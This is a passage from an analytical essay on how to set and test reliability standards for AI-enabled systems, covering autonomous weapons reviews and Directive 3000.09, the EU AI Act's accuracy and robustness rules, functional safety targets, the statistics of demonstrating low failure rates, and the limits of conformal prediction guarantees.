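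The drafters would also have to choose whether to limit the share of civilian objects that a weapon strikes or the share of its strikes that are wrong. Suppose a weapon strikes 95% of the military trucks it encounters and 1% of the civilian ones. In a desert with 40 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, it would on average strike 38 military trucks and 0.1 civilian trucks, so about 0.3% of its strikes would be wrong. In a city with 5 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, it would on average strike 4.75 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so about 68% of its strikes would be wrong. A treaty that allowed a weapon to strike up to 1% of civilian trucks would permit this one in both places, while a treaty that allowed up to 1% of strikes to be wrong would permit it only in the desert. The second limit is closer to what matters in an attack, but testers cannot apply it without first assuming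 a mix of military and civilian trucks.

A numerical limit also faces a political obstacle, because the law forbids attacks on civilians outright and a government might not want to sign a text that seems to permit a weapon to hit 1% of them. The limit would not have to permit such attacks. It could serve as a minimum standard for approving a weapon, while commanders would still have to make sure that each attack was lawful. Still, the obstacle helps explain why states have found it easier to agree on numbers for self-destruct mechanisms.

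### Reliable for a task and a user

In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood concludes that people should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. Wood starts with the simplest kind of failure, a rifle jamming. A rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. The rate also depends on who carries the rifle, because a trained marine clears the sand out and a novice may not. If a rifle has no single jamming rate, an autonomous weapon is even less likely to have a single failure rate, so Wood would expect any single number to mislead.

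Suppose a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles and rockets engages 99% of them, and wrongly engages one in 1,000 of the other flying objects it tracks. On a warship far from shore, it might track 10 missiles and 20 other objects a day, for an average of 0.02 wrong engagements. If the army mounts the same gun at a base in the middle of a city, it might track 10 rockets and 2,000 other objects a day, including ambulance helicopters, news drones and large birds. The average would rise to 2 wrong engagements a day, even if the rate stayed at one in 1,000, which nobody has yet tested over the city.

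The gun's task has also changed. At sea it has to stop missiles from hitting the ship, and shells that miss fall into the water. In the city it has to stop rockets without killing people who live nearby, and both stray shells and pieces of intercepted rockets may fall on houses. An engineer who counts engagements would report 99% in both places, but a commander needs to know how often the gun can protect the base without hurting anyone outside it, which that figure does not measure.

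The number of wrong engagements also depends on the crew. If air traffic controllers help the crew mark 1,900 of the 2,000 objects as off limits, only 100 remain that the gun could wrongly engage, and the average falls from 2 wrong engagements a day to 0.1 without any change to the software.

So the example supports Wood on both the task and the user. It shows that a report needs more failure rates, not that they are useless. A thorough report on three environments, four tasks and two levels of crew training would contain 24 failure rates, each requiring its own tests. Wood also argues that a system must be predictable to be reliable. Its failure rate must be predictable, but its individual failures need not be, as with the car that fails on one journey in a million.

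The argument fits Article 36 well, because a weapon's expected use already includes a task, a place and a trained crew. A favourable review of the gun at sea is therefore little reason to approve it in the city. This matters in practice because most experience with autonomous weapons comes from places more like the sea. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a human operator who can intervene.

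### Directive 3000.09

The American directive is the most detailed public example of a state outside the Protocol turning these concerns into testing requirements. It applies within the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, and it supplements the legal review. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data.

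The directive defines failure broadly, as any case in which a weapon does not perform as intended, whether because of a software error, a confused operator, jamming, a decoy or a situation nobody anticipated. So a manufacturer cannot excuse a bad result by blaming the enemy. But the duty to minimise failures requires only that the risk of unintended engagements be "acceptable" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, and the directive contains no figure. An under secretary must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and on concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For AI, officials are to develop testable requirements from the department's ethical principles. One of these principles demands testing within "explicit, well-defined uses", which is quite close to Wood's position.

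Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before the first decision and a full one before the second. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The gun in the example could qualify both on the warship and in the city, because the exemption depends on the targets, the purpose and the supervision, not on how many civilians live nearby. It would still need testing and a legal review in both places.

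The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals when the military need is urgent, but the directive's separate testing requirements still apply. According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has enacted a section that covers notification of these waivers and also contains provisions on legal reviews.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be both reliable under given conditions and robust, meaning that they maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can measure reliability once somebody has listed the conditions, but nobody can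 list every condition outside the intended ones.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual revision makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but ninety days is a short time for a rewrite. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had sufficiently analysed the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

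### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In early 2026 reliability became the subject of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted, however, that such weapons may prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

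Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. The Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. TechCentral.ie quotes another statement in which Amodei again gave reliability as the reason for the exception on weapons. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that many see this rule as a response to the dispute.

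Amodei's statement does not give a failure rate or specify a weapon, task or place. It is incomplete by Wood's standard, since a model might be good enough at identifying warships on the open sea but hopeless at recognising a soldier who is trying to surrender. The statement is more convincing as a claim about evidence, because a supplier can reasonably object that nobody has shown the failure rate to be low enough, even if nobody knows the rate. More testing could settle whether it is low enough for a particular task. Testing would do less to answer Amodei's other concern, that without proper oversight these weapons cannot exercise the critical judgement of professional troops, because testers would first have to agree on what good judgement requires in each case.

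The Pentagon also has a reliability argument. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, and a weapon that its supplier can switch off during a war is not very reliable. But "any lawful use" still leaves the question Anthropic raised. If a model mistakes civilians for combatants often enough, there may be no lawful way to use it in a populated area, and the legal review should find this out. The state makes that decision, and neither a seller's warning nor a seller's assurance binds the reviewer. However, a reviewer who sets the warning aside should have test results from the conditions in which the weapon will operate that justify doing so.

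## Accuracy and robustness in product safety law

States review their own weapons, usually in secret, whereas manufacturers in the European Union have to show that their products meet published laws before selling them. They can often do so by following a technical standard. For example, the law requires toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be too large to swallow or inhale. The standard EN 71 sets a test for this using a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and a toy fails if a part fits entirely inside it.

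Lawyers call the general wording in the law an essential requirement. European legislators have left technical details to standards since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Commission asks one or more of the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to write a harmonised standard. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way.

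Before selling the product, the manufacturer also needs a conformity assessment, a documented check against the requirements. Manufacturers of many products can do this themselves. For riskier products, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for the task.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same method for AI. It places detailed requirements on two groups of high-risk systems. The first group contains AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including the one on medical devices. The second group contains systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants.

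Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Accuracy roughly means how often the outputs are correct, and robustness means how well the system keeps working when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults and suggests backups as one way to achieve this. Systems must also withstand attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes.

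Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must test the system before sale. The provider must define beforehand metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The provider must also declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

Fixing the threshold before testing is a useful safeguard, because a company that sees the results first can choose a threshold that its system passes. But the Act sets no thresholds. Article 15 only directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

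### The threshold, the data and the confidence

Suppose a company develops a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It first has to choose a metric. If 100 out of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, a program that never reports one is 99% accurate. The company therefore measures sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the program finds, and sets a minimum of 95%. (It also needs a limit on false alarms, or a program that reports a collapsed lung in every X-ray would pass.)

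The company chooses the 95% itself. A notified body may object that it is too low, but the Act sets no figure to compare it with. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a checklist that treats whether error rates are documented as a yes-or-no question, but whether the thresholds are suitable as a matter of judgement in context.

The program then finds 192 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 96%, which meets the threshold. However, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true sensitivity is at least about 93%. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 specifies a confidence level, or whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the confidence bound, so it is unclear whether the program passes. The company could declare either "96%" or "at least 93%" in the instructions on the basis of the same test.

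The choice of X-rays may matter even more. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured the probability that a program for detecting collapsed lungs would give a random X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without. The probability was 87% overall, but 94% for patients with a chest drain and 77% for those without. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so the program did worse on the patients who were more likely to need a diagnosis. A test set that represents a hospital's archive well can therefore still be a poor guide to how much the program will help the hospital's doctors.

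A standard could fairly easily require, for example, a 95% confidence bound and separate results for patients with and without chest drains. The threshold for acceptable accuracy is harder to standardise because it depends on what happens after a mistake. A program that misses one collapsed lung in ten may be useful if a radiologist also checks every X-ray, but dangerous if nobody does.

### The timetable and the missing standards

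These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites the late preparation of standards as one reason.

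Systems already on the market get more time. If the X-ray company lawfully sells one copy of its program before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Companies and authorities will have to work out whether retraining the program on new X-rays counts as such a change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

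The amendments also moved machinery, including robot lawnmowers, out of the group to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate machinery regulation. These requirements must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give enough protection to replace parts of the AI Act.

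The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 they decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation will have to wait for the standard's next version.

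So far only one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, has legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates that effect to 14 October 2026. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, which is how the company organises its work, and does not specify how accurate its product must be. Draft standards on risk management and cybersecurity went out for consultation in May 2026.

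Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. In late 2025 the two subjects still shared a draft, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. They now have separate drafts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its work on accuracy. The planned standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for collapsed lungs. It could still require companies to justify their thresholds and report their uncertainty. But if it leaves the threshold entirely to the company, authorities may have to presume that a figure chosen only by the company is "appropriate".

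The delay also affects who assesses the product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. For high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if harmonised standards also cover all of the Act's technical requirements, or if the Commission has adopted common specifications to fill the gaps. With only the quality management standard in force, a manufacturer could not meet this condition.

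The committees that write these standards may answer questions that the legislators left open. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the committees' work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers companies non-binding guides on accuracy and robustness.

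### Targets in failures per hour

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, while other fields set numerical targets. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems people rely on for their safety, such as emergency shutdowns. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the lowest level allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 to one million hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the top one allows one dangerous failure in 100 million to one billion hours.

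Aviation regulators derived their target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic system failures. To keep the total at one per ten million hours, each failure could occur at most once per billion hours. Because the derivation is explicit, critics of the target can identify which assumption they dispute.

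A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody demonstrates such a figure by flying one aircraft and waiting. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an emergency shutdown has two identical channels, either of which can stop the machine. Each channel fails about once in a million hours, and a technician tests and repairs both every 1,000 hours. A failed channel then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, and the other has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in that time. Since the first failure can occur in either channel, the rate at which both fail is about

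2 × (1/1,000,000) × (1/2,000) = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

Two ordinary channels would therefore fail together only once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. If 1% of failures have a common cause, such as a flood that disables both channels at once, these alone occur once in 100 million hours. The combined rate is then about one failure in 91 million hours, which just misses the top level. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into preventing shared failures, for instance by using different parts or separate power supplies.

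Engineers do not usually calculate a failure rate for software, because a program does not wear out. An error in the code causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 instead prescribes stricter development methods at higher safety levels. The aviation standard DO-178C works in a similar way. At its highest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to the requirements, and show that their tests exercised every decision in the program.

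These methods do not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept them partly because of aviation's good record, but their assumptions can still be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing did not classify an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

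### Why learned components do not fit

A learned component is hard to fit into such a calculation because its error rate is a share of cases, while the target is a number of failures per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often the difficult cases arise. If the lawnmower's camera misses 2% of feet, and a foot comes close once in 100 hours of mowing, the mower makes one dangerous mistake in 5,000 hours. That is 20 times the rate allowed by the lowest level of IEC 61508. In a garden where children play and a foot comes close every hour, the rate is 2,000 times the limit. A resistor's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers have tables for the effects of heat and vibration, and they have no such tables for how a mower's failure rate varies between gardens.

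Redundancy helps less when networks make the same mistakes, and networks trained on similar photographs tend to do so. If two networks each miss 2% of feet and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same foot 0.04% of the time. If half of each network's mistakes are on feet that the other also misses, both will miss the same foot 1% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

Engineers knew long before they used neural networks that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For a robotic mower that relies on a camera and a neural network, a bumper that stops the blades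 on contact is a better backup than a second network, because it works even if the boots it hits are muddy. The safety argument then depends mainly on the bumper.

The rules for software development are also hard to apply, because a neural network contains no written instructions to which engineers could trace a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is fairly pointless too, since many networks perform the same multiplications and additions for every photograph, and testing with a single photograph of an empty lawn could run nearly all of the code.

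Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), a team working with the US Department of Defense, make a similar point in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They write that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how complex learned models behave. They also contrast these models with deterministic software, because nobody can test a learned model in all conditions. This contrast is less convincing, because nobody can test most ordinary programs that fully either. A routine with two 64-bit inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input combinations. The important difference is that engineers can also learn what ordinary code will do by reading it.

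### Attempts to build a counterpart

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt the development process. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes "learning assurance", a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a component learns. Applicants define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and check the training and the finished model separately. In the paper, EASA expected to limit the use of learned components at the two highest levels of software assurance, where a failure could destroy an aircraft or kill some of the people on board. EASA followed the paper with a formal proposal in November 2025. Under the 2026 amendments, European aviation rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but the Act does not replace aviation's own approval system.

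EASA's concept paper also asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its expected error. For independent examples from one fixed mix, a simple bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error exceeds the training error by no more than

√[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where H is the number of different models that training could produce and n is the number of training examples. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. To guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 110 billion examples. Mathematicians have found sharper bounds, and a separate test set gives a much better estimate from far fewer cases. But even a gap of one percentage point is huge compared with the failure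 rates that aviation requires.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, which is stronger than any test result. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for some of the networks in an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The system consisted of 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Their inputs were quantities such as the distance, speed and direction of another aircraft, so the researchers could write the requirements as inequalities. Such a proof would be much harder for the lawnmower, because nobody knows how to write an inequality that is true of exactly those photographs that contain a foot.

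SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint process standard for learned components since 2019. The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing functional safety standards. For the second, they can find additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For the third, no known set of methods is enough. More detailed specifications, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

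Kapusta and colleagues propose organising the evidence around a claim instead of a failure rate. Developers claim that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without "unacceptable risks", and support this with a structured argument and evidence. They must also keep checking the claim after the system enters use. Unlike a single error rate, this argument can combine test results, proofs and backups such as the lawnmower's bumper. But somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, the developers will need evidence strong enough to support that figure.

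## How much testing a failure rate requires

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose testers show the lawnmower's camera 1,000 photographs of feet and it misses none. Its measured failure rate is zero, but this doesn't show that it will never miss a foot. The useful figure is the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a chosen level of confidence.

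### The rule of three

If the camera's true failure rate is p, it has a 1 − p chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small rates ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The bound is therefore roughly

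p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean photographs give a bound of about 0.3%. Showing that the camera misses no more than one foot in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean photographs. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant rate, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion clean hours. A single machine would need some 340,000 years.

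The 95% is roughly how often the test will catch a camera that misses exactly one foot in 1,000, not the chance that a camera that passes is within the limit. A camera with that miss rate will get through 2,995 photographs without a miss about 5% of the time. A regulator who approves every camera with a clean run will therefore let through, on average, no more than 5% of the cameras that are worse than the limit.

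The test often rejects cameras that meet the limit. A camera that misses one foot in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 and failing. Even a camera with a tenth of the permitted miss rate fails 26% of the time. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a camera far better than the law requires or a longer test that allows a few misses.

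### When a test fails

To allow for one failure, the tester adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

With one failure, the bound is about 4.74/n. If the camera misses one of the 2,995 photographs, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Supporting the original claim with one miss takes 4,742 photographs.

The tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow and when to stop. Extending the test from 2,995 to 4,742 after one miss, and approving the camera if it misses no more feet, gives it two chances to pass. A camera that misses exactly one foot in 1,000 would pass at the first or second attempt 7.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

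Developers would usually rather fix a problem than count it as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the new fault may be. They thought developers could gain confidence in a fix only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is even greater for the mower, because its developers would fix the camera's model by retraining it, which may change its response to photographs it used to get right. The 2,994 passes would then be results for a model no longer in use, and the developers would have to start the count again from zero.

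### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at the same time would shorten the wait to 114 years.

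They also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to extrapolate from debugging. Each repair lowers the failure rate, so engineers can fit a curve to the falling rates and extend it to the target. For one experimental program, the curve reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to run several versions of the program and use the majority's output. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody could confirm, at very low failure rates, that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and are independent, two of the three should fail together about once in 33 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of noticing.

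Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. The number of tests depends on how many decisions the system makes, and flight controls make ten or more a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

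The lawnmower's camera is not another exception, even though a computer can run it on millions of photographs overnight, because people first have to collect photographs from enough different gardens and decide which ones contain a foot. This work, rather than the computing, limits the size of most tests of learned systems.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. For someone who knows nothing else about it, they derived

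P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. One can dispute their mathematical description of knowing nothing, but no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

A less strict target would be easier to test but would allow more failures. Littlewood and Strigini defended the aviation target of one failure per billion hours by noting that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. At one per million hours, each aircraft would need only about 3,000 failure-free test hours, which is quite feasible. However, the fleet would then have about 100 such failures on average over the same period.

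### Miles without a death

Road deaths are also too rare to measure easily. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that level of confidence as evidence that a car is safe.

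The figures above assume that nobody dies during the test. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming that they are safer at all, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If they are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. The human rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

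Less serious events are much easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock estimate that testing for reported injuries requires 3.9 million miles without one, which their hundred cars could drive in two months. Large fleets have since made some comparisons possible. A study by IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers.

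Some critics still call the argument's assumptions simplistic. Strigini (2025) defended it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini thinks the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, and if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Real cars receive software updates, so the second condition is hard to meet for 12.5 years. The first condition suggests using other evidence as well.

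### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian statistics combines test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. The assessor states a degree of belief before the tests, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini discussed this approach in 1993 but did not expect much from it. If testing can last only 1,000 hours, an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure essentially has to believe that before testing starts.

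A development method's good track record is only limited evidence that its next project will succeed. By their formula, a method that has succeeded on all n earlier projects has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again, so after ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new project is just like the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

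A more promising version begins with the possibility that the program contains no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed combining confidence in this possibility, gained from strict development standards, with a record of failure-free running. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and it then passes n tests. If it does have faults, let x be the chance that it would have passed those n tests anyway. The chance that it will pass another n is

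(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The assessor does not know x but can assume its worst value. A very unreliable program would probably have failed already, and a very reliable one will probably pass again, so the worst value lies between them, at x ≈ 0.49, where the chance is still 97%. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the worst-case chance is 83%, still far better than the one half that complete ignorance would give.

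This works for a short program whose engineers have checked every line against its specification. But nobody can be 90% sure that the lawnmower's camera has no faults, because it missed 2% of its test photographs. An assessor could instead start from 90% confidence that the whole system, including the bumper that stops the blades, causes fewer than one injury in a million hours. That confidence would have to come mainly from the bumper, or from earlier mowers that were similar in relevant ways.

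Later work has tried to make the assessor's starting point harder to abuse. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for doubts about whether tests are independent and applied their method to a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a collection of starting points and worked out the most pessimistic forecast among them. Methods like these make good use of prior evidence, which someone still has to produce.

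### An average is not a promise about each case

Even a very tight bound on a failure rate describes an average, which can leave a lot unknown. Conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching guarantees to the outputs of learned systems, is a clear example. The system gives a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases.

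Suppose a program sorts vehicles in drone images into tanks, military trucks, civilian trucks and ambulances. For each image, it gives every class a score between 0 and 1. The developers run it on 999 labelled images that they did not use for training, and note the score of the correct class in each. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and find the 950th, which might be 0.12. From then on, the program reports every class that scores at least 0.12. A clear image may produce only "tank", and a blurred one "tank or military truck".

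The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If a new image comes from the same mix as the other 999, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the top 950, in which case the program reports the correct class. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, which has to report larger sets to meet it.

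But the 95% is an average over all vehicles. Suppose 5% of them are ambulances, and the program's set always contains the right answer for the other vehicles and never for an ambulance. The overall rate is

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%,

exactly as promised. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor's predictions about a blood pressure drug could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Ordinary error rates hide the same problem, as with the car that fails only in fog.

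More testing helps once someone has thought of ambulances. The developers can rank the scores for ambulances separately, or count failures on ambulances alone, where 59 tests without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of no more than 5%. But some ambulances may appear at night, covered in mud, or both. Twenty such yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, and testing each combination 59 times would take about 62 million tests.

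Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful 95% guarantee for every individual case. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, from earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, showing that any method with such a guarantee for numerical predictions would have to give ranges of infinite average length for nearly all cases that do not recur exactly. The doctor could tell a patient only that the drug might change their blood pressure by any amount. No earlier patient had exactly the same age, history and measurements, so without further assumptions this patient might respond quite differently from people who are almost identical.

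Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. Ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall meet it, because even if all the errors fall on one group of that size, they affect only 5% of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this without assumptions about the data. Better results are possible for a limited list of groups chosen in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews several newer methods that improve individual predictions or give approximate guarantees.

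The most helpful assumption would be that similar cases have similar outcomes. Engineers routinely rely on it when they infer that a bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will also carry a 30-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. Learned systems can also change their answer after a small change to an image. Further testing can therefore improve average performance and protect named groups, but it cannot by itself guarantee the outcome in each case, which the ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes" would require if read literally.

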